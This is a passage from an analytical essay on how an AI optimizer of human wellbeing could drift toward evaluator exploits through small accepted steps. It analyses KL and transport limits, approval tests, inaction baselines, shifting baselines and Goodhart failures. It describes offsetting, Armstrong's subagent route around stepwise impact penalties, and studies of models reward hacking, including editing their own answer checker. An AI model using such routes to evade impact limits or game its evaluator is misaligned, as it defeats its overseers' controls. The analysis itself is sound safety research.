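A modest attachment is enough to stop the drift early. But ten rounds of data would hardly show whether a population will stop at about five units or never stop.

This result doesn't depend on the discrete rounds. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) has a similar model in continuous time, in which a recommender pulls on each user and the user's inner beliefs pull back. If the recommendation always stays one unit ahead of the user, solving the model's equation for a single topic and identical users gives a stopping point equal to the recommender's pull divided by the user's attachment. For small $a$, this is nearly the formula above.

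A theorem in Proskurnikov and Tempo's tutorial shows that if everyone in a network can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, then a single person with some attachment is enough to guarantee that opinions settle. However, the point where they settle may be very far away. When everyone listens to the same average, only the mean attachment matters. If 1 percent of people have an attachment of 0.2 and the rest have none, the mean attachment is 0.002, and the average settles at about 25 units.

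The starting points may also move. Someone born thirty years into the process starts from the lives they find around them and has no attachment to how people lived before the optimizer. In *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents*, Tian and Wang (2016) found that people with some attachment to their initial opinions generally fail to agree on a single issue, but reach consensus over a series of issues under certain conditions on the network. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) also models a series of discussions, each starting from the outcome of the last.

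In the example, a generation with an attachment of 0.05 moves almost 0.95 units before it stops. If its children take the result as their own starting point, they move another 0.95, and the fourth generation passes three units. With an attachment of 0.2, it takes fifteen generations to pass three units. The step limit has the same problem, except that here the reset happens between generations of people and no designer chose it.

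Attachment also holds back good influences. Suppose the source stays fixed at a better way of living, as a public health campaign might, and has the same weight of 0.05. People without attachment eventually adopt it fully. With an attachment of 0.05 they move 49 percent of the way toward it, and with 0.2 only 17 percent. A population that is hard to steer into an exploit will also be slow to take up something that would help it. Designers can choose the anchor's memory, but not how attached people are to their present lives.

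### Whether people behave like this

The Friedkin–Johnsen model has made accurate predictions in experiments with small groups. *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions* (Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 80 people in 23 groups were asked to plan the food for a voyage from California to Hawaii. Each person first wrote down a preferred split between carbohydrates, protein and fat, then discussed it with the group. The researchers measured how much weight people gave one another, so they had no parameters left to fit. The model's predictions correlated at 0.978 with people's final positions and at 0.829 with how far they had moved. The second figure is the better test because the instructions required at least 45 percent carbohydrates and allowed at most 35 percent protein, so almost any sensible guess would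 have correlated well with the final positions.

Ninety percent of the final positions also fell within the range of the group's starting positions, which fits the claim that people who talk only to one another don't move outside that range.

Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026) question the averaging in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*. They argue that people are drawn to common opinions, which may be far from the mean. If nine people estimate a quantity at 100 and one says 0, the average is 90, but a conformist would probably say 100. They tested this on data from an experiment in which participants estimated the correlation in a scatter plot, saw up to three other answers and could then revise their own. Their model fitted the revisions better than DeGroot averaging in many of the conditions they examined. In simulations, it often produced faster shifts toward the ends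 of the scale.

People's conformity could slow the anchor's movement or speed it up, depending on how common the new way of living already is. *Opinion Dynamics*, a survey of the field by Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), describes a model by Serge Galam in which people meet in small random groups and everyone adopts the choice of their group's majority. In groups of three, if a share $p$ of people hold a choice, the share after one round is $3p^2 - 2p^3$. Companion living, at 1 percent of the toy population, would shrink to 0.03 percent, so the optimizer would have to work against conformity to spread it at all. Above one half, conformity spreads the choice further, and a share of 60 percent grows to 97 percent in five rounds even if the optimizer does nothing more. In groups of four, where a tie favors the existing way of living, the new one has to start above about 77 percent to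 spread this way.

Together, these models leave the size of the restraint very uncertain. Qiu and colleagues, who proved that mutual trust between people and an AI system can lock a group into a false belief, also leave open how the forces that pull people away from lock-in interact with the feedback loop. The experiments measured opinions over a single conversation or a few quick revisions, and attachment to a way of living over decades could be much stronger or weaker. The stopping point is most sensitive to attachment when attachment is weak. In the example, a fall in attachment from 0.2 to 0.05 moves the stopping point by 0.75 units, and a further fall to 0.01 moves it by another four units.

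## What counts as an acceptable step

Designers could ask whether a step lowers the evaluator's score, whether people want it, or whether it goes beyond what would have happened anyway, instead of limiting its distance from present lives. In the table, $Q_t$ is present lives and $P$ is lives after the step, as before. $B_t$ is how people would live by then if the optimizer did nothing from now on.

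| Test | The step may go ahead if |
| --- | --- |
| Closeness | $D_{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q_t) \le \varepsilon$ |
| Score | $\mathbb{E}_{P}[s] \ge \mathbb{E}_{Q_t}[s]$ |
| Approval | the people now living, or most of them, prefer $P$ to $Q_t$ |
| Inaction | $D_{KL}(P \,\Vert\, B_t) \le \varepsilon$ |

### Closeness and score

The closeness test fails in the worked example with the normal distribution, since every 0.02-nat step passes and people still end up worse off than they began. The test does catch sudden changes. If a fault in the evaluator made companion living look wonderful overnight, a 0.15-nat limit would keep most people from switching before the next update, and someone might notice the fault in the meantime. But the limit applies equally in every direction, so it slows the spread of a cure as much as that of a sedative.

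The score test catches harm that the evaluator can detect. An evaluator trained on ordinary lives will have learned that people do badly without sleep or money, so a step that takes away either one will usually fail. But the test passes every step of the worked example, because an exploit scores well by definition.

The score test can also block repair. Suppose that after round 50 the designers find out what has happened and propose to move people from a mean of 10 back to 5, where wellbeing peaks. That would lower the average score by 5 points, so the proposal would fail the test until someone corrected the evaluator. The closeness test would permit a gradual return, but it would take 25 rounds under the same 0.02-nat limit.

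### Approval

People know things about their own lives that no evaluator has learned. If companion living left them lonely in a way the score didn't reflect, they could vote against more of it. Approval is therefore the only one of the four tests that could catch an exploit directly.

Majority approval is a weak version of the approval test. In a population of three equal groups, two thirds of the people would approve a step that gives two groups one point of wellbeing each and takes three points from the third. After three such steps, with a different group losing each time, everyone is one point worse off than at the start. A closeness test wouldn't prevent this, because the steps can be arbitrarily small. The score test would, if the evaluator were accurate here, because average wellbeing falls with each step.

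Requiring everyone to approve each step blocks this route, but it would also block most useful changes. If each person ranks ways of living consistently, and everyone prefers each step to staying put, then everyone also prefers the last way of living to the first. It is unclear whether people rank consistently when the steps are very small.

### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may advance the dial by one setting, and each time he receives 10,000 dollars. He may never turn it back. Each week begins with a trial period in which he can compare different settings before the dial returns to its place, so he knows what lies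 ahead.

Each week he has the same reason to advance, which is that he gets 10,000 dollars for a change he can't feel. If he advances every time, he reaches the top setting after about 19 years with ten million dollars, but in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to go back to setting 0. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000.

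A whole population could drift in the same way. Suppose that every year the optimizer offers people a slightly better AI companion and ten more minutes a day with it, in place of ten minutes with other people. Hardly anyone would miss the ten minutes. After thirty years the companion takes up five hours a day, which few of the original voters would have accepted as a single offer. Asking people after each short interval whether they are satisfied, instead of asking beforehand, has the same problem.

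### Whether every step is reasonable

Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, accept that each turn of the dial is reasonable on its own but deny that the whole series is. Their answer relies on what they call vague projects, aims that no single action completes or ruins. Writing a book is an example. Reading one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon won't stop anyone from finishing a book, but always reading one more will. Such a project requires a person to do enough over the whole period, but at any given moment it only permits them to work on it, even if something else would be more pleasant.

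The self-torturer has two vague projects, to live relatively free of pain and to make enough money. Under the first, he may stop at any of many settings, even though the next turn, judged alone, would still look worthwhile. He goes wrong only if he continues until the pain is unacceptable. So a pattern of choices can be irrational even though no single choice in it is. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that someone who gets only one such offer should take the money.

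They also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets the earlier turns, thinks his pain comes from an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems rational at every step but still ends up in agony. An acceptance test that uses only the present population and the proposed step likewise leaves out the earlier steps and any that may follow. A voter born late in the series also doesn't know about the earlier steps, unless someone has kept a record and the voter believes it.

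Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy deny that every turn is reasonable. In their version, which Tenenbaum and Raffman recount, the self-torturer first tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. He describes the lowest and highest settings differently, so somewhere in between, two neighboring settings must differ in how often he gives a particular description. He might call one of them moderately painful 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent. That is evidence that the next setting hurts a little more on average, even if he can't feel the difference on any one occasion. Once he counts that extra pain, at some point the payment will no longer make up for it.

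Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with a smoker for whom each cigarette brings the same pleasure and the same small, independent chance of cancer. Every choice is identical, so if each is judged separately, the smoker should smoke either every cigarette or none. That rules out smoking a few and then quitting, even though doing so seems perfectly sensible.

This is a good objection to a theory of rational choice, but simple arithmetic supports Arntzenius and McCarthy when the subject is wellbeing rather than preference. If wellbeing fits on a single scale, the change over a whole series is the sum of the changes at each step, so a series that ends below its starting point must include at least one step that lowers wellbeing. In the worked example, the first such step is round 26, which lowers the average by 0.004 points. An exact test of wellbeing would stop the series there, but a survey would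 probably miss the fall. If people's reports vary with a standard deviation of one point, designers would need two surveys of about a million people each to have a good chance of detecting it.

Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, makes a similar argument using utility curves. In his example, each payment is worth 5 units of utility, and the disutility of the pain grows by about a third with each setting. The self-torturer does best at setting 10, and from setting 16 on he is worse off than if he had never started. If his preferences are vague, the best setting is a range rather than a point, and under ordinary utility theory he should still stop somewhere within it.

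### Why this is not the paradox of the heap

The series resembles the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so if we keep removing grains until five remain, those five should still be a heap, which is false. The paradox arises because the word "heap" has no sharp boundary.

Tenenbaum and Raffman say that the self-torturer is deciding at each setting whether a little more pain is worth the money, not looking for the boundary between bearable and unbearable pain. Elson thinks that this comparison creates its own sorites. No particular turn seems to be the one at which the extra pain outweighs the payment, but there must be one, and Elson holds that which turn it is is either unknowable or indeterminate. If so, it is false that advancing is always worth it, just as it is false that removing a grain never turns a heap into something else.

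The argument about moving anchors doesn't depend on who is right about this. A sorites leads to a false conclusion, so one of its premises must be wrong. The fifty steps of the worked example show only that people end up living the final lives, not that those lives are good. The example also doesn't rely on a vague word, because "acceptable" there means that a number is below a limit. Vagueness does matter for the approval test, because voters who can't say where a change becomes too much have no obvious place to refuse.

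### Judging against the recent past

What voters remember affects what they approve. In year 30 of the worked example, with one round a year, average wellbeing is 0.04 points lower than in year 29 and 0.1 lower than in year 25, but 2.4 higher than at the start. The decline is hard to notice for voters who remember only the previous year, and also for those who compare the present with the start, because the earlier gains outweigh it.

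In the one-page essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how such references move. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as the baseline and measures losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and the smaller stocks become the new baseline. Pauly's evidence was anecdotal, as the title indicates.

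Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005) by interviewing 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species as the young ones, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had once been common, although this was within living memory.

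Age alone explains part of the difference. An old fisher has had more years to watch species decline, and so would name more losses even if each generation passed on everything it knew. *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth and colleagues, 2009) sets stricter conditions. To demonstrate the syndrome, researchers must show that the environment changed and that people's perceptions are consistent with the biological data, so interviews alone are not enough. The paper also distinguishes generational amnesia, where the young never learn what came before, from personal amnesia, where people forget their own experience.

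Personal amnesia could move a reference within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues estimated how quickly this happens for weather. They matched more than two billion Twitter posts from the continental United States to local temperatures by county and week, and measured how much people talked about the weather. People commented less on unusual temperatures after experiencing them repeatedly. Their reference for normal weather appeared to be the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

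If people judged their whole lives this way, a reference from five years back would always be one standard deviation behind the present in the worked example, however far the population had moved in total. That is a large extrapolation, because Twitter users aren't a cross-section of the country and falling silent about a hot week isn't the same as approving of it. Moore and colleagues found that the temperatures kept making posts more negative after people had stopped remarking on the weather. So asking people whether life seems normal might miss a decline that a measure of mood would still detect, at least until people came to prefer what they had.

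### What would have happened anyway

The inaction test doesn't hold the optimizer responsible for changes that people make by themselves. It comes from research on *side effects*, the changes an AI system makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require. Researchers in this area reduce the system's reward for any departure from a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this baseline is a reference for measuring impact, not a standard of performance, so a small departure may still be bad.

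Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began. This is the equivalent of a fixed anchor, and it is the baseline that led their agent to take a person's sushi off the conveyor belt.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

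They combined these with several measures of departure. One of them, *relative reachability*, averages how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state of the world. Breaking a vase, for example, makes every state with an intact vase unreachable.

The inaction baseline solved the sushi problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it created another. In a second simulated world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that is carrying it toward destruction. The vase breaks in the comparison world, where the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure for the rest of the episode. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. An optimizer that had cured a fatal disease would have a similar incentive, because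 the survivors would be dead in the comparison world.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent left the vase alone because it was penalized for each change only once, when it made the change. Relative reachability with this baseline did well in all three of the main test worlds. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the baseline partly because it never penalizes an agent that does nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends a related method, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, and adds a guarantee on how often violations occur, although a series of steps can go wrong even if none of them is a violation.

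For human lives, the table uses the stepwise version, which often adds nothing to the closeness test. If people wouldn't change unless the optimizer acted, then $B_t$ is the same as $Q_t$, and the inaction test permits all fifty steps of the worked example. The version that compares with inaction since the start is much stricter because it limits the optimizer's total effect. It can still end badly if people would have harmed themselves on their own, since it keeps the optimizer close to what they would have done.

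### Delayed effects

Krakovna has since described a trade-off between the two inaction baselines. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once for opening the door, and the open door then becomes the default, so the agent has no reason to close it.

Comparing projected futures, which is how Krakovna and colleagues handle the vase that breaks later, doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a car accelerates toward a red light while a pedestrian is in the crossing. The forecast includes a collision, so the agent receives a penalty when it accelerates. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent brakes later. Once the car is moving, a collision is the default outcome, so braking would count as a departure from the baseline. The baseline that starts from the beginning gives the agent a reason to brake, but also a reason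 to put the vase back on the belt.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a possible compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window and compares the result with inaction over the same window. The agent would then close a door it had opened, but it wouldn't reverse old changes that other people have since built on. For an anchor on human lives, a longer window would catch more delayed harm. But each new window would still start from wherever the last one ended, so the total harm could grow as before.

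Krakovna's own proposal is to keep the baseline that starts from the beginning and rely on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. If the agent is rewarded for as long as the vase stays intact, and not just for picking it up, it gains nothing by putting it back. When human lives are involved, the reward is the evaluator's score. The proposal would protect people who survive because the disease was cured, since their lives score well, but it would also protect an evaluator exploit, since that scores well too.

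### What it means to do nothing

Each inaction baseline needs a definition of doing nothing. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that toy environments usually have one built in, unlike the real world. Krakovna also thought it was probably impossible to build a useful measure of impact without any information about human values. For example, an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool has done no harm if the water was ordinary, but may have done a lot if it was special.

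Doing nothing can also be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where letting go of the wheel means a crash. If the penalty counts only losses relative to doing nothing, the agent can spill coffee all over the car without penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. If the penalty counts every difference from doing nothing, the agent is penalized for steering to avoid the crash.

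An optimizer that people depend on creates the same problem. Suppose it runs a health service and takes over a few more clinics each year, whose doctors then lose their skills, so switching it off would do more harm every year. If the test counts only losses, the optimizer can let care deteriorate every year and still pass, because the comparison world deteriorates faster. If the test instead counts every difference, as the version in the table does, the optimizer could eventually fail just by keeping the service running.

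### Handing the work to another system

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* sets out a more direct way around the stepwise baseline, found by Stuart Armstrong. The agent first builds a *subagent*, a second system that pursues the same reward, and then does nothing forever. Since the agent's latest action is always inaction, in a world without randomness the actual world and the comparison world are identical and the penalty is zero. The subagent can then do whatever raises the reward, as long as it leaves the agent able to keep doing nothing. The argument works for any measure of distance, since the distance between two identical states is zero.

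Krakovna replied that this overlooks the step in which the agent builds the subagent. If the penalty compares projected futures, one forecast includes the subagent and all its later actions, and the other doesn't. To capture this difference, the designers can choose a measure that detects any departure from the state before the subagent existed. The agent is then penalized for the subagent's effects before they occur.

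Armstrong objected first that this requires a general way to identify subagents, which he suspects is impossible. Krakovna answered that the designers only need to recognize the starting state, which seems right for the measure in question. Armstrong's second objection was that the penalty for building a subagent has to be larger than the penalty for the agent's other options, not just above zero. The agent is penalized once for building the subagent and never afterward, and the subagent may be skilled enough to keep the measured effects small, so building it could carry a smaller penalty than almost any other useful action.

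Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters and added a reason an agent might build a subagent: doing so in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline for the rest of the episode. On the winding road, where the agent can incur a penalty for every turn of the wheel under the stepwise baseline, this would reduce the total penalty. Krakovna regards this as a general flaw in comparing projected futures that still needs fixing.

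No experiment settles the question, since both sides reason about idealized agents with perfect forecasts. The subagent could also be human because, as Naiff and Goel note, an agent could persuade a person to do its bidding. An optimizer that acts on human lives would have many chances to do so, for instance by helping to found an organization that promotes companion living.

Armstrong's analysis also indicates when such a step would escape an anchor on human lives. Some impact measures track what the agent itself can do, and a subagent can get around limits on the agent's power. The distribution of human lives reflects effects on the world regardless of who caused them. The organization's effects therefore count in full if the designers compare that distribution with a world in which the optimizer never acted. But if the comparison restarts at every update, the organization already exists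 when the next period begins, and everything it does afterward counts as what people would have done anyway.

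## Whether small steps can reach the evaluator's failures

Premise 4 of the argument is that some series of steps, each passing the acceptance test, leads from present lives to an evaluator exploit. The worked example with the normal distribution has such a series because its exploit lies at the end of a smooth slope of rising scores. A real evaluator's errors may not lie at the end of such a slope. Whether small steps can reach them depends on the shape of the errors and on how the designers measure step size.

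### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which selecting for a measure can stop serving the goal. In *regressional* failure, the score is wellbeing plus random noise, so the highest-scoring lives owe part of their score to lucky noise. If wellbeing and noise vary equally, only half of any gain in score is a gain in wellbeing. People still benefit, so this kind of failure doesn't create an exploit.

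Even errors that depend on wellbeing don't create one if everything follows a normal distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, worked out the average wellbeing $G$ of lives whose score $M$ is above a high threshold $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m,$$

where $a$ is the variance of wellbeing, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. The numerator is the covariance between wellbeing and the score. So if the two rise together in ordinary lives, wellbeing keeps rising with the score however far the optimizer goes. An exploit needs a relationship that changes somewhere.

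In *extremal* failure, the relationship changes outside the range where people observed it. Sometimes the fitted model was too simple, like the straight-line score in the worked example, and the error grows gradually. In other cases, the world works differently past a certain point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads correctly up to its design tolerance and too low beyond it. An evaluator with this second kind of error could be right about every life up to the boundary, so its record would not reveal the errors beyond it.

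*Causal* failure occurs when acting on the world breaks the relationship between the score and the goal. For example, people who have many conversations may tend to be healthy because healthy people go out more. In that case, an optimizer that fills someone's day with conversations raises the score without improving their health. This can start with the first step, although that step may be useless rather than harmful.

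*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with its own goals, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. If a company that makes AI companions were paid according to the evaluator's score, it would have a reason to search for the evaluator's errors, including errors that gradual change would never reach.

### Connected and isolated exploits

Premise 4 depends on what lies between ordinary life and the exploit. An exploit is *connected* if a chain of small changes leads to it and the score rises with each change. It is *isolated* if every chain of small changes to it passes through lives that score badly.

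Small steps could lead to companion living. If each extra ten minutes a day with the companion raises the score a little, someone with 16 waking hours can go from spending none of them with the companion to spending all of them in 96 small steps.

Small steps might not reach heavy sedation. A light dose leaves people drowsy at work, and an evaluator trained on ordinary lives will probably have learned that exhausted people who lose their jobs are doing badly. A heavy dose with round-the-clock care could leave people reporting perfect contentment, which the evaluator might score highly. An optimizer that adjusted everyone's dose slightly, and kept only the changes that raised the score, would reject the light dose and so never reach the heavy one.

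But that protection depends on the optimizer having to change each person's life slightly. A limit on KL divergence imposes no such requirement.

### One person in a million

KL divergence does not depend on how similar different ways of living are. It would be the same whether sedation were one small change away from ordinary life or a thousand.

Suppose one person in a million already lives the exploit, and the exploit scores one point higher than ordinary life. If $\beta$ is 2, each round of tilting multiplies the odds of living the exploit by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

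| Round | Share living the exploit | KL divergence of that round (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.015% | 0.00002 |
| 20 | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| 24 | 14% | 0.013 |
| 28 | 55% | 0.031 |
| 32 | 90% | 0.013 |

The exploit's share of the population passes one half in the 28th round, and the KL divergence in any round is at most about 0.03 nats. Heavy sedation can spread without anyone living an intermediate kind of life. If light sedation scored five points below ordinary life, it would become rarer while heavy sedation spread.

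A smaller starting share delays an exploit surprisingly little. The number of rounds the exploit needs to reach half the population is about $\beta\ln(1/p)$ divided by the score advantage, where $p$ is the starting share. If $\beta$ is about twice the score advantage, an exploit with a starting share of one in a billion would take 42 rounds.

A KL limit rules out any way of living that has a share of zero in the anchor. But if the designers smooth their estimates, the anchor can give heavy sedation a share of one in a million even if no patient lives that way, and the limit then permits the same 28 rounds of drift.

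### Limiting how far each life moves

The main alternative is to measure how far people's lives move. The *Wasserstein distance*, or transport distance, matches each old life with a new one and takes the smallest possible average change:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,[d(x,y)].$$

Here $\gamma$ ranges over the ways of matching lives in $Q$ with lives in $P$, and $d(x,y)$ is how different lives $x$ and $y$ are. If everyone slept exactly eight hours and then began to sleep five minutes longer, the transport distance would be five minutes, but the KL divergence would be infinite because nobody slept that long before.

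A transport limit therefore allows new ways of living, which removes one cause of stagnation. But a limit on the average still allows jumps. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) points out that any Wasserstein limit, however small, includes distributions that give some probability to any outcome. If heavy sedation is ten units from ordinary life, an average limit of 0.1 units lets 1 percent of people jump the whole way in one step, so fifty steps could move half the population.

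The designers would have to cap the change in each individual life to force everyone through the middle. With a cap of 0.1 units, each person needs 100 steps to make the same journey and can't skip the ones that score badly. This is the strictest of the three limits, and it also stops a person from recovering quickly from an illness or leaving a bad job. It requires a measure of how different two lives are, and if that measure leaves out something important, people can move a long way without it counting toward the cap.

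*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes the mathematics behind this contrast. Under Wasserstein geometry, probability moves only by transport. Under Fisher–Rao geometry, it disappears in one place and appears in another. Repeated tilting follows Fisher–Rao geometry, because each way of living grows or shrinks in proportion to its current share. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) calls this "teleportation" and notes that purely local methods struggle to cross between well-separated clusters. Teleportation is therefore an advantage for sampling from a distribution with several clusters.

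In human populations, most people probably change their habits gradually, but people also copy others outright, and the young can take up a way of living without having tried the alternatives. A stretch of low-scoring lives would therefore delay the spread of an exploit until a few people had crossed that stretch, but would make little difference afterward.

### What over-optimization looks like

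The best-known measurements of gradual failure come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the truth, as Ackermann and colleagues later did. As they optimized against smaller reward models trained on its choices, the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

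$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta_g d) \quad\text{or}\quad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta_g \ln d).$$

The first formula is for picking the best of $n$ answers and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta_g$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula on data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

Under the first formula, the gold score returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of its peak. Under the second, it returns at about 7.4 times. The worked example with the normal distribution happens to have the first form, with its peak at 12.5 nats and its return at 50. The gold score therefore falls over a long stretch while staying above its starting value.

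Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mostly to extremal failure and interpreted $\alpha$ as reflecting regressional failure. They didn't expect their models to be capable of causing adversarial failure, and warned that the pattern might not hold for models that are. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach a similar result, so a KL limit that is safe for one optimizer may not be safe for another.

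More data about human preferences lets a model be optimized further before this failure occurs, but the distance grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found, and proved for a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence is the larger of the two, moving further risks over-optimization. Doubling the useful distance therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. A fixed set of comparisons supports only a limited total distance, but a moving anchor doesn't limit how far the model moves in total.

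Other failures have been sudden. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. In five cases, more capable agents scored worse on the true reward, and in four of those five, their behavior changed abruptly at some level of capability. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed instead of short journeys, small models helped a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp because that let the cars already on the highway keep moving.

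These jumps show that an exploit can be out of reach for one optimizer and easy for its replacement. They occurred between separately trained models of different sizes, so they don't show that one optimizer would jump between two updates of an anchor. A step limit would still slow a replacement optimizer down. But if some people already lived in the way that exploits the evaluator, a KL limit would slow it only as much as in the table above.

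### How rare exploits take hold

More recent experiments follow exploits from their first appearance. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept absurd answers, such as a single opening brace. The researchers planted 14 patterns of this kind in the model's earlier training at different rates. They calculated each pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of accepted examples per training step, which depends on how often the model produces the pattern and how often the judge accepts it.

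In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six of them. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. Before planting, the model had produced such patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and the runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

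Finite sampling limits the one-in-a-million example. Under the tilting formula, a rare exploit grows from the first round, but a trainer who samples 256 responses per step would see a one-in-a-million response about once every 3,900 steps, and an optimizer can't favor a response that was never sampled. How much this helps depends on how many people the optimizer observes. At a rate of one in a million, a town of 100,000 probably has nobody living the exploit, while a population of eight billion has about 8,000 people doing so.

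Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. Correct answers to these are rare, so an accepted exploit stands out from the other answers, and it was reinforced about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy problems. By analogy, an exploit of a wellbeing score might spread first among people whom the optimizer has no good way to help.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on the starting point. Models worked on arithmetic puzzles and could edit the program that checked their answers. Six of eight models never learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained these six on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2 percent of which cheated. After that, most of the larger ones learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating 96 percent of the time, though Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever did.

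*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing connected exploits against isolated ones. The researchers gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and measured whether the favored feature correlated with good answers. On an instruction-following task, the model began to exploit the bonus for certain words at step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at step 478. The favored words correlated slightly with good answers, while self-praise correlated with bad ones. In two of the eight settings, the model never exploited the bias. The six where it did are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that an exploit is easier to find when scores rise gradually on the way to it.

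Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. In five of those six cases, the behavior became at least 40 percent more frequent within the next 100 steps. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern within a single session. Models playing a series of word games often needed several games to discover a hidden solution, and then almost always used it again.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analyzed 325 training runs on programming problems and found that models that cheated more at the start didn't necessarily reach widespread cheating sooner. The order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem also mattered. In one setting, sloppy programs that passed the visible tests were fairly common at first, but programs with hard-coded answers, which were much rarer, came to dominate. A survey of the most common evaluator errors at the start of training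 could therefore miss the one that later spreads.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a small KL limit can fail to make even a single step harmless, unlike in the cases so far. A distribution of scores is *heavy-tailed* if the share of scores above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. For any such distribution, there are others with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from it arbitrarily close to zero.

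The proof moves a tiny share of the population to enormous scores. Choose a threshold $t$ and raise the share of people who score above it to $c/t$. Each of them gains about $t$ or more, so the average rises by at least about $c$. The cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)},$$

where $\bar F(t)$ is the share who scored above $t$ before. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to nothing as $t$ increases.

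Suppose the share of people whose lives score above $x$ is $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1. Moving 1 percent of people to scores above 1,000 raises the average by at least 10 points and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Moving ten people in a million to scores above 1,000,000 also raises the average by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the share were $e^{-x}$ instead, the distribution would not be heavy-tailed, and either move would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

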